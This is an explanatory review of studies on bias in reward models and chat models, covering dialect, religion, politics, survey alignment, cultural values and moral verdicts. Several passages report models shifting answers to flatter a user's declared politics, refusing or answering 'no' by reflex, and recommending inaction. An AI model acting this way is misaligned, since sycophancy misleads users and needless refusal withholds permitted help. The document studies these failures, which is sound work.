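Elle tested three ways to correct a poor match by telling the reward model whose opinion to use: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the person with its answer. None reliably improved the match. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard scale), and most models matched the groups better with no description. Adding "the user comes from a family that treats weddings as a duty" to the prompt may therefore do little to change which verdict scores highest.

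The same project tested for stereotypes by having each model score a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicted the stereotype and one that made no sense in context. UltraRM gave its highest score to the stereotyped sentence 46% of the time and to the one contradicting it 35% of the time. Another model, Beaver, favored each of the three about equally often, but this isn't evidence of fairness, because it also failed to single out the sentence that made no sense. Most of these results date from late 2024, and newer models may differ.

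### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used a rule-based program to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 RewardBench examples from what they call White Mainstream English into AAL.

With AAL wording, all 17 models became worse at picking the preferred answer, by four percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the wording was mainstream, and to an answer that disclosed a PIN when it was AAL.

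When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English above the same reply in AAL. Training with these scores would teach a chatbot to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what the speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less desirable than one that used standard English.

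The main weakness of the experiment is its translations. Speakers of AAL had judged that the translation rules preserved meaning well, but they rated one set of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Reward models might therefore have given lower scores because of clumsy spelling rather than the dialect. The researchers also scored 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, and the result was much less clear. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher and two showed no significant difference. Those texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they don't closely resemble chatbot answers. The experiment shows that machine-translated AAL lowers scores, but it doesn't show how much natural AAL does.

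### Religion, ethnicity and other groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, started from real people's ratings. The participants in PRISM had rated chatbots' answers to their own prompts and given details about themselves. For each pair of answers, the researchers checked whether the reward model preferred the same one as the participant. They then calculated the agreement rate for each group and took the gap between the highest and lowest. The gaps for nine reward models were:

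| Characteristic | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

The gap between religious groups stands out, but part of it may be due to chance. The measure uses only the two most extreme groups, and a small group can easily be one of them. PRISM probably had few followers of folk religions, for example. One of the nine models had a religious gap of 10.1 points that was not statistically significant, though the 16.1-point gap was. The participants also wrote their own prompts, so a group could have a low agreement rate because its members asked about more divisive subjects.

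Li and colleagues thought that larger models tended to be fairer, although the largest one they tested, with 27 billion parameters, had the widest religious gap. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) examined eight leading reward models and found significant differences between groups in all of them. The differences were smaller in the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench.

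In another test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with the reward model. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Christian ones −6.94, Muslim ones −7.08 and Buddhist ones −7.23. If the gap between the non-religious and Buddhist averages held for a single question, the reward model would predict that 71% of labellers preferred the non-religious answer. But GPT-4o may misrepresent what Buddhists think, so a low score could mean that the reward model penalises Buddhist opinions or only a caricature of them.

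The researchers also tried to reduce the differences between groups by further training two reward models to score the groups' answers equally, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For the Llama-based model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 points to 3.1, but accuracy fell sharply, from 91.6% to 81.8% on ordinary chat and from 84.9% to 73.9% on difficult chat.

Equal scores also don't make the chatbot neutral. If the repaired reward model gives the same score to an answer that treats the wedding as a duty and one that treats it as a choice, the relative odds of the two answers stay as they were after supervised fine-tuning, so the chat model keeps the demonstrators' preference.

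### Left-leaning scores after training on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

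Liberal labellers could explain why the earlier reward models scored left-leaning statements higher. To remove their influence, the researchers trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used three sizes of the Pythia base model and four sets of facts, covering science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the new reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models.

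Political content in the factual datasets was an obvious possible cause of the reward models' political lean. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. The researchers removed it before training, but the lean still appeared.

Style was another possible explanation for the reward models' left lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained "not" more often, for example, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements with that word. To check, the researchers trained a simple model that counts short runs of words and can learn little except style. It leaned in a similar way on the dataset of everyday facts, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its results did not match those of the larger models.

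Left-leaning statements may have been true more often, but this does not seem to fully explain why the fact-trained models favoured them. The explanation is plausible for climate change, where one side's statement may contradict the science, yet the models leaned no further left on that topic than on average. They leaned furthest left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and they favoured the right on taxation.

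The left lean may also come from the base model. Pythia could have learned from its training text to associate factual writing with left-leaning opinions, and training on facts would then strengthen both. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit other leanings from their base models, which makes this explanation more likely, though they did not test political leanings. All 12 combinations used Pythia models, so they are closer to one repeated observation than to 12 separate ones. Repeating the experiment with Llama, Gemma and Qwen would be a good test.

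The statements could also be the cause. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, and if it argued the left's case more fluently, a reward model might have scored the fluency of the writing rather than its politics. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written statements can introduce bias, and they don't settle on a cause. The base model seems the most likely source on present evidence, but nobody has shown this for political bias.

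### From the score to the chatbot

A biased score affects a chatbot only if it changes which answers training favours. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, worked out when this happens. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male, and that should have the same right answer. Then they scored the same answer under both prompts in each pair. The answer scored higher under the "white" prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 73.8%.

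Most of this bias cannot affect the chatbot's answers. On average, the white or male version of the prompt added about 0.24 to the score of any answer. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. If every answer to a man who missed his sister's wedding scores 0.24 higher than the same answer to a woman, that difference does not train the chatbot to treat the two users differently.

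A smaller part does not cancel. Answers scored slightly higher under the prompt the chat model had written them for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, so the reward model slightly favours answers tailored to the person's group. If the word "woman" in the prompt raised the score of "family should come first" more than that of "it was your choice", the chat model would learn to give women that first, sterner answer.

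Demir and colleagues confirmed that such a bias can spread. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people, so that it began with few habits about race or gender. After ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward model, its answers were more helpful but differed more between groups in substance, tone and the person's assumed ability. They tried four changes to the training, including one that compares answers to both versions under the same prompt, and all four slowed the growth of the bias without stopping it.

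The dialect experiment compared replies in mainstream English and African American Language to the same prompt, so its result could affect training. Even so, a reward model's bias may not change the chat model's behaviour. The chat model might never write the favoured answer and so never be rewarded for it, or the KL penalty might outweigh a small difference in score. The open reward model Starling ranked countries in an order that did not carry over to the chatbot it helped to train.

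None of these tests covers ChatGPT, because OpenAI's reward models are not public. OpenAI has its own base models and labellers, so the direction of a bias in Llama-based or Gemma-based reward models does not indicate the direction in OpenAI's. OpenAI could let outside researchers check without releasing the models, by scoring a published list of prompts and answers and releasing the scores. Where a language model with written instructions now grades the answers, the scores would also depend on those instructions, so a useful test would have to include them.

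## Opinion surveys given to chat models

OpenAI keeps its reward models private, but anyone can ask ChatGPT questions. Pollsters have spent decades asking people about abortion, religion, work and family life, and have records of thousands of people's answers. Researchers can give a chat model the same questions and see which groups its answers resemble. This tests the finished model, so the results combine the effects of every stage of training.

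### How the comparison works

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by Pew Research, an American polling organisation. The dataset includes the answers of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over. The researchers give the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it gives to each letter as the next token. They set aside the option of refusing and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 100%.

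The score is the alignment measure that Elle later applied to reward models, 1 − W / (N − 1), where N is the number of options and W is the distance counted in steps along the scale. Suppose a survey asks how important it is to attend a sibling's wedding, with four options from "very" to "not at all". The public splits 10/40/40/10, and the model always picks option 2. 40% of the public chose the same option as the model, 50% are one step away and 10% are two steps away, so W is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The score is 1 − 0.7/3, or 0.77.

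A model that gave each option a probability of 25% would score 0.90 despite expressing no opinion. A decisive model loses points even when it picks one of the most popular answers. A single person who chose option 2 would also score 0.77.

### The shift and the narrowing in OpenAI's early models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The base models came closest to people with moderate or conservative views and low incomes, and OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to liberals and people with high incomes. The scores of two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the later text-davinci-003, show what happened:

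| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model matched all of these groups less closely than the base model did. Liberals and high earners moved to the top because their scores fell least. The difference by income is also small, since the richest and poorest groups are only 0.016 apart in the second column.

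Much of the general fall probably comes from narrower answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, and it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which no large group of Democrats would do. To separate this narrowing from the shift, Santurkar and colleagues also compared the model with an exaggerated version of each political group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 resembled the exaggerated liberals and moderates more than the real ones. RLHF theory predicts this result when the KL penalty is weak, though a survey of finished models can't confirm the cause.

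Human feedback did not make every model more liberal. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so the liberal shift must have depended on something in OpenAI's data or methods. Even OpenAI's models gave answers closer to those of conservatives on some topics, including religion. The groups whose opinions were closest to the tuned models' answers resembled the young graduates among InstructGPT's labellers in some respects, but Santurkar and colleagues warned against inferring who the labellers were from a model's answers.

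Most models matched a particular group's answers a little better when told to respond as a member of that group, but they still matched some groups better than others. The groups that every model matched poorly included people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

### Nine open models, before and after training

The OpenAI models were finished products that the company had only partly described in public. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) chose open models whose developers had released versions from different stages of training. They tested two base models (Llama 2 and Mistral), three versions after supervised fine-tuning and four finished chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

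To compare opinions, Ryan and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 questions from surveys in many countries. Most of the questions had been asked in only a few countries, so they kept the 245 that people in all seven of their chosen countries had answered. Their measure of agreement, one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always gave "a fair amount" would score no better than one that always gave "not at all".

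Training moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. For Llama 2, the gap between its agreement with the United States and its agreement with each country changed as follows:

| Country | Base model (points) | Chat model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base models agreed with Nigerians more than with Americans, but after training every model agreed more with Americans. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans. The shifts were a few percentage points, and they occurred both in Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on human rankings, and in the other three chat models, which were trained on rankings by GPT-4.

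A second test measured how well the models understood different kinds of English. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other tries to guess it. Each transcript stopped just before the correct guess, and the model had to supply the word. Both base models were right only about 5% to 8% of the time, whether the speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian. Fine-tuning one version of Mistral raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for Americans, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Accuracy improved for all three groups, but the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.1 points across the models. Most of this change came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added little.

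The results for other languages were better than the developers had aimed for. On reading comprehension in nine languages, most models improved significantly in most languages, and none got significantly worse. One set of fine-tuning examples, meant to be in English, was 13.1% non-English, which probably explains why models trained on it improved so widely. It contained only 71 examples in Bengali, and all four chat models got worse in Bengali on a second test, which asked them to extract answers from a passage.

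Ryan and colleagues also collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model behind the chatbot Starling score 181 countries as answers. On average, it ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. Its ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll had a correlation of 0.93 with that of American adults.

The Starling chatbot's ranking of countries stayed close to that of its base model, Mistral, and correlated poorly with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries seldom came up during preference training, so the training did little to change those answers. The test of the chatbot was indirect, because it compared the probabilities the model assigned to sentences, which also depend on how common a country's name is. But the explanation fits how reinforcement learning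 works, since the reward model scores only answers to prompts that the developer includes.

### Political questions since 2025

The leftward lean has persisted through several generations of ChatGPT. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave 1,540 Pew questions to GPT-5, GPT-4o and four models from other companies. All six models gave answers closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

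The leftward lean seems to have weakened. *"Turning right"?* (2025) gave several versions of ChatGPT the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. In more than 3,000 tests, newer versions stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant but moved to the right within it. According to a summary in Vasilyev's *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira et al., 2026) put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. It found more hedging and a small drift to the right, often when a new model came out. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found little change, except in Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

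Two other kinds of evidence don't rely on multiple-choice answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn role-play and rated them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven leaned left, including a GPT model that scored 29, and Grok's score did not differ significantly from zero. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics. If only Republicans had perceived it, the gap between their own views and the models' answers could have explained the result. Users trusted a model's answers more when it had been instructed to be neutral.

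OpenAI's own test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), measures ChatGPT against a standard of no political bias in any direction, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had asked whose opinions a model reflects. The test has about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to equally charged conservative wording. Some prompts concern family life, including one whose neutral version is "Are young moms happy?" and whose charged conservative version asks why so many young women are "brainwashed to believe that children are a curse".

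ChatGPT answers in its own words, and another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted prompts showed little or no bias. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. The estimate covers all answers, including help with recipes and spreadsheets, so it doesn't measure how often political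 answers are slanted.

The grader was one of the two models that came out best, and it could easily miss a slant that it shares. OpenAI also set the standard, so somebody there had to decide where several legitimate viewpoints exist, as somebody did for the reviewers of 2022. The company wrote the test in American English, using topics from American party platforms, and says that early results elsewhere look similar.

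An outside test partly supports the claim of progress. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used pairs of politically opposed prompts to check whether a model was equally helpful to both sides and equally warm or critical in tone. The average score rose from 40.4% for GPT-4o to 64.7% for GPT-5, in line with OpenAI's account, but fell to 43.0% for GPT-5.2 before recovering to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. An improvement in one release may therefore not last. Anthropic uses similar paired prompts to test Claude and other companies' models.

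### Values across countries

Researchers who study culture often use the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Answers to ten of the questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride, determine a country's position on a map with two axes. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. In 2024, Tao and colleagues put five GPT models on this map and found them near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

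In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be given a position. The other ten, including some Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half. GPT-4o, one of two OpenAI models in the study, was at (3.66, 0.18), close to the earlier GPT average of (3.35, 0.50).

The exact positions mean much less. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, were about three units apart. A more friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between real countries. Nguyen and Ahmad summarise the problem in a ratio for each model and question:

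noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much the answer varies when the researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is how much it varies between 30 versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is how much the models' average answers differ from one another. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and for GPT-4o on six questions out of ten.

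The ratio is a good reason to distrust a ranking of models by culture. It is a weaker objection to the finding that models lean Western, because the denominator measures how far models differ from one another, not how far their answers are from those given in Jordan or Nigeria. If every model gave the same very Western answer with a little noise, the ratio would be enormous even though they all leaned Western.

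An older study, *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (Yuan, Che and colleagues, 2024), only partly supports the Western label. It measured ChatGPT on 13 cultural values and compared it with 60 countries and regions. ChatGPT ranked first for gender equality, which fits the label, but it also leaned towards collectivism, which people seldom associate with the United States. Its overall pattern across nine of the values did not significantly resemble that of any of the 60. A model trained to be considerate and fair may score highly on values that rarely go together in one society, in which case it would be misleading to say that it shares a particular country's outlook.

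### Forced choices and wording

The most common objection to these surveys is that they make a model choose an answer when it might otherwise decline. Santurkar and colleagues found that models refused as little as 1% to 2% of the time in the multiple-choice format, although developers train them not to take sides on contentious issues. Röttger and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' positions changed when they could answer freely. A survey may therefore bring out an opinion that a user would never see in conversation.

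The order of the answer options can also change a model's answers. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models, none from OpenAI, standard psychological tests of sexism, racism and moral values. Rephrasing the items had little effect, and most models stayed about as consistent as 150 people who took both versions. Reversing the order of the options reduced consistency much more. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism test and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism test, so these models were responding largely to the position of the options.

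Base models are especially hard to survey. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research that found that their answers depend too much on phrasing for surveys to measure their bias. In the experiments with controlled mixtures of opinions, base models chose the first option almost every time. These findings cast some doubt on every comparison of a model before and after training. However, Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and shuffled options, and their results held, so the shift they found probably isn't due to layout alone.

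The defence of surveys is stronger for finished chat models. Vasilyev cites studies in which answers stayed fairly consistent across paraphrases, formats and languages, though less so on controversial topics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites another study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in answers and phrasing less than 2%. The Political Compass also has a known fault that should make the usual left-wing result less likely. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements on it that favour the right and only 20 that favour the left, so a model that tends to agree with everything should score as right-wing, but the models still scored as left-wing.

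Vasilyev's own experiment tested how stable chatbots' ratings are over time. For 30 days in autumn 2026, five versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot, but not ChatGPT, rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents. Two versions asked on the same day disagreed about whether an action was good or bad in only about 4% of cases. For most versions, the change in ratings over 25 days was smaller than the difference from another chatbot's ratings. But Vasilyev also found three changes in the companies' services that shifted the ratings with little or no sign to the user. Researchers who survey a chatbot through its public website therefore can't assume that they are testing the same system a month later. Consistent ratings can also be unfair, since several chatbots can share a bias.

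### Who seems to be asking

People adjust their answers to the interviewer, and models may do the same. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with the 500 questions that most divided the parties. The six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of these questions. When the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" was added, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%, with GPT-5 at 14%. Calling the questioner a progressive Democrat had a smaller effect, raising the figure to between 85% and 93%.

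The researchers argue that models already treat the usual questioner as someone who wants left-leaning answers. When the models were asked to describe the person behind the survey, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also reported that this person wanted the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) describes a test of 21 models, all of which adapted their answers to the user's politics.

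However, a model could read the added sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect. When the questioner was instead a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the effect was in the same direction but smaller.

Another of their results suggests that the lean doesn't come mainly from the models tailoring their answers to an assumed left-wing academic. On the 30 most divisive questions, they presented the questioner as an ordinary American or as a retiree filling in a postal survey. If such tailoring explained the lean, these introductions should have moved the answers well to the right. The answers moved by about 0.03 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 when the questioner was presented as a conservative Republican. GPT-5 therefore seems to lean left by default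 and to have a strong tendency to drop that lean when a user declares other politics.

### From survey answers to decisions and advice

Survey answers would matter most if they predicted what a model does when someone brings it a real problem, which Barmettler tested with Swiss politics. On a voting questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss parliament had also completed, 66 models leaned left. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and had them vote yes or no. One refused nearly all the votes. The other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the centre party on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with the centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

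One likely reason is that left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that becomes cautious when it sees a specific law will agree with them less without becoming more right-wing. Two of the models, Grok and Mistral, voted no on at least 83% of the proposals, whether these came from the left or the right.

GPT-5.4 voted the same way as the Swiss public on 47 of the 48 referendums (97.9%), but it may have memorised the results. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but the two models with the clearest figures, neither of them from OpenAI, had only eight such votes each. Memorisation could also explain the move to the centre, although Barmettler argues that it couldn't. A model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that usually win, and in Switzerland those tend to be in the centre. The move is still interesting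 because most of the other models also shifted, even though they matched the public much less closely.

Jung and colleagues compared models' test scores with their behaviour in three everyday tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to black and white people who were moving house, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to treat black and white house-hunters less equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth. Models' answers to the moral values questionnaire were weakly or negatively related to the advice they gave. The researchers suspect that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers caution that the models learned in training, while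 a request for a letter does not.

These comparisons rank models against one another, which limits what they can disprove. If all the models lean about equally far left, the small differences between their scores may be mostly noise and predict nothing, even though the shared lean affects everything they write. The same limit applies to Barmettler's finding that a model's questionnaire score did not predict its votes, because the eight models had given very similar answers. The shift towards the centre that Barmettler found is better evidence against surveys, because the models' average moved.

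*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) came closest to the situation of someone asking for advice. Five small open models, in both base and tuned versions, were given 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. They first chose one of two actions, then wrote longer answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the most important. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, such as honesty or privacy. The values behind the short choices correlated only weakly with those that came early in the long answers. Tuned models were somewhat more consistent than base models, but even answers with five arguments and answers with ten often prioritized different values.

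Some of that inconsistency must come from the measurement, which ranks 301 values using another model's labels, and larger models may be more consistent. A survey also records only which option a model picks, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a missed wedding gets several paragraphs, and the reasons that come first may influence them as much as the verdict.

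## Experiments on verdicts about people's conduct

A chat model acts as a social judge when it gives verdicts on people's conduct, character or customs, such as whether a user was wrong to skip a sister's wedding. A survey shows what the model's answers imply about family duty in general. To test its verdicts on particular cases, researchers give it the same case twice with one detail changed.

### Testing a judge without knowing the right verdict

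Suppose a woman tells a chatbot why she skipped a wedding, and it says she was wrong. A man then tells the same story in the same words, and it says he wasn't. If gender makes no moral difference to the case, at least one of the replies must be mistaken. One can tell this without deciding whether skipping the wedding was wrong.

The argument also gives a minimum error rate. Every pair of replies with different verdicts contains at least one mistake, so if a share f of the pairs differ, at least f/2 of all the verdicts are mistaken. On a subjective question, a mistake is a departure from a given standard, and the minimum holds for any standard that treats the two cases alike. Someone who thinks family weddings are compulsory and someone who thinks they are optional would count different replies as mistakes, but both would find at least f/2 of the verdicts mistaken.

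The test works only if the changed detail is irrelevant, and people can disagree about that. It also needs a comparison with chance, because a chat model may give different verdicts on the same prompt. If the verdicts change equally often in both directions, the model is unreliable but not biased towards either side. Passing the test proves little by itself, since a model that gave everyone a verdict of "wrong" would also pass.

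### Doing nothing and saying "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four chat models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) describes the paper's four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first study, the models and 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

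In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference for inaction "omission bias". People have it too, and tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow by doing nothing.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the group problems, but this difference may come partly from the same preference for inaction. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required none.

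The second study used 474 new participants and reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. This revealed a yes-no bias, a tendency to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. An earlier abstract of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception.

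The third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media, the paired questions asked whether the user would be in the wrong for doing something and whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. The gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Some answers of "no" to both questions could be reasonable, because both choices may be acceptable. People read the same questions and showed a much smaller gap, which partly answers this objection.

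In the fourth study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had strong omission and yes-no biases. The base version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, the biases must come from the data or method used to fine-tune the chat version rather than from fine-tuning in general.

This is good evidence that chat training contributed to the bias in one family of models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human rankings. Training for chat usually combines demonstrations with preference training, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. A before-and-after comparison can also hide the base model's part in a bias, as Itzhak and colleagues found when they swapped the fine-tuning data of two models.

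Human rankings would at least be a poor way to catch the problem. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's responses are not enough to detect such biases. In the training described for InstructGPT, a labeller ranks several answers to one prompt. "No, you shouldn't leave the call" and "No, you shouldn't stay on it" may each be a sensible answer. A labeller would notice the contradiction only by comparing the two, which the ranking task doesn't require.

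### What lies behind the yes-no bias in newer models

A model may answer "no" because of the verdict it expresses, the word itself or its position, since "no" is often printed second. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", could affect models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

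Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes of this bias in ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models gave more than 1.35 million answers to questions about 20 established dilemmas, using different amounts of reasoning. Huang varied whether the question asked about approval or opposition, which answer came first, and whether the options were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B.

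The basic calculation can be shown with the wedding. One question is "Was I wrong to skip it?" and the other is "Was I right to skip it?" Let p₁ be the probability that the model blames the user when "yes" means blame, and p₂ the probability when "no" means blame. Then

lean = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull = p₁ − p₂

The pull and the lean both run from −1 to 1. If the model blames the user 30% of the time on the first wording and 90% on the second, the pull is −0.6, which is strongly towards "no". The lean is 0.2, which means the model still tends slightly to blame the user after the effect of the wording cancels out.

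Huang then split the pull into a part that follows the word and a part that follows its position on the page. The neutral labels revealed a further effect, an attraction to the affirmative verdict. Asked whether it approves, a model with this attraction tends to choose the option meaning that it does, and asked whether it opposes, it tends to choose the option meaning that it does, whatever the label or position. With reasoning switched off, three of the models gave these results:

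| Model | Total pull in yes/no questions | From the word | From the position | Attraction to the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Negative figures in the first three columns mean a bias towards "no" or towards the option printed last. The two Claude models look heavily biased towards rejecting things, but the bias almost disappears with neutral labels, so it must have come from the answer's wording and position. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary test with flipped questions, yet it had the strongest bias towards the affirmative verdict of any model in the study. Presumably a bias against the word "yes" cancels this out in ordinary yes/no questions.

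The bias that Cheung and colleagues found therefore has several parts, and the mix varies between models. Reasoning also changed the mix. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's total pull by 0.70. As Luna's reasoning effort rose, its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22, while its total pull hardly changed. The low reasoning setting often had no effect, because Luna skipped reasoning on 60.5% of its calls at that setting.

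How much any of this matters depends on how close the case is. Huang fitted the answers with

p = σ( (θ ± m) / s )

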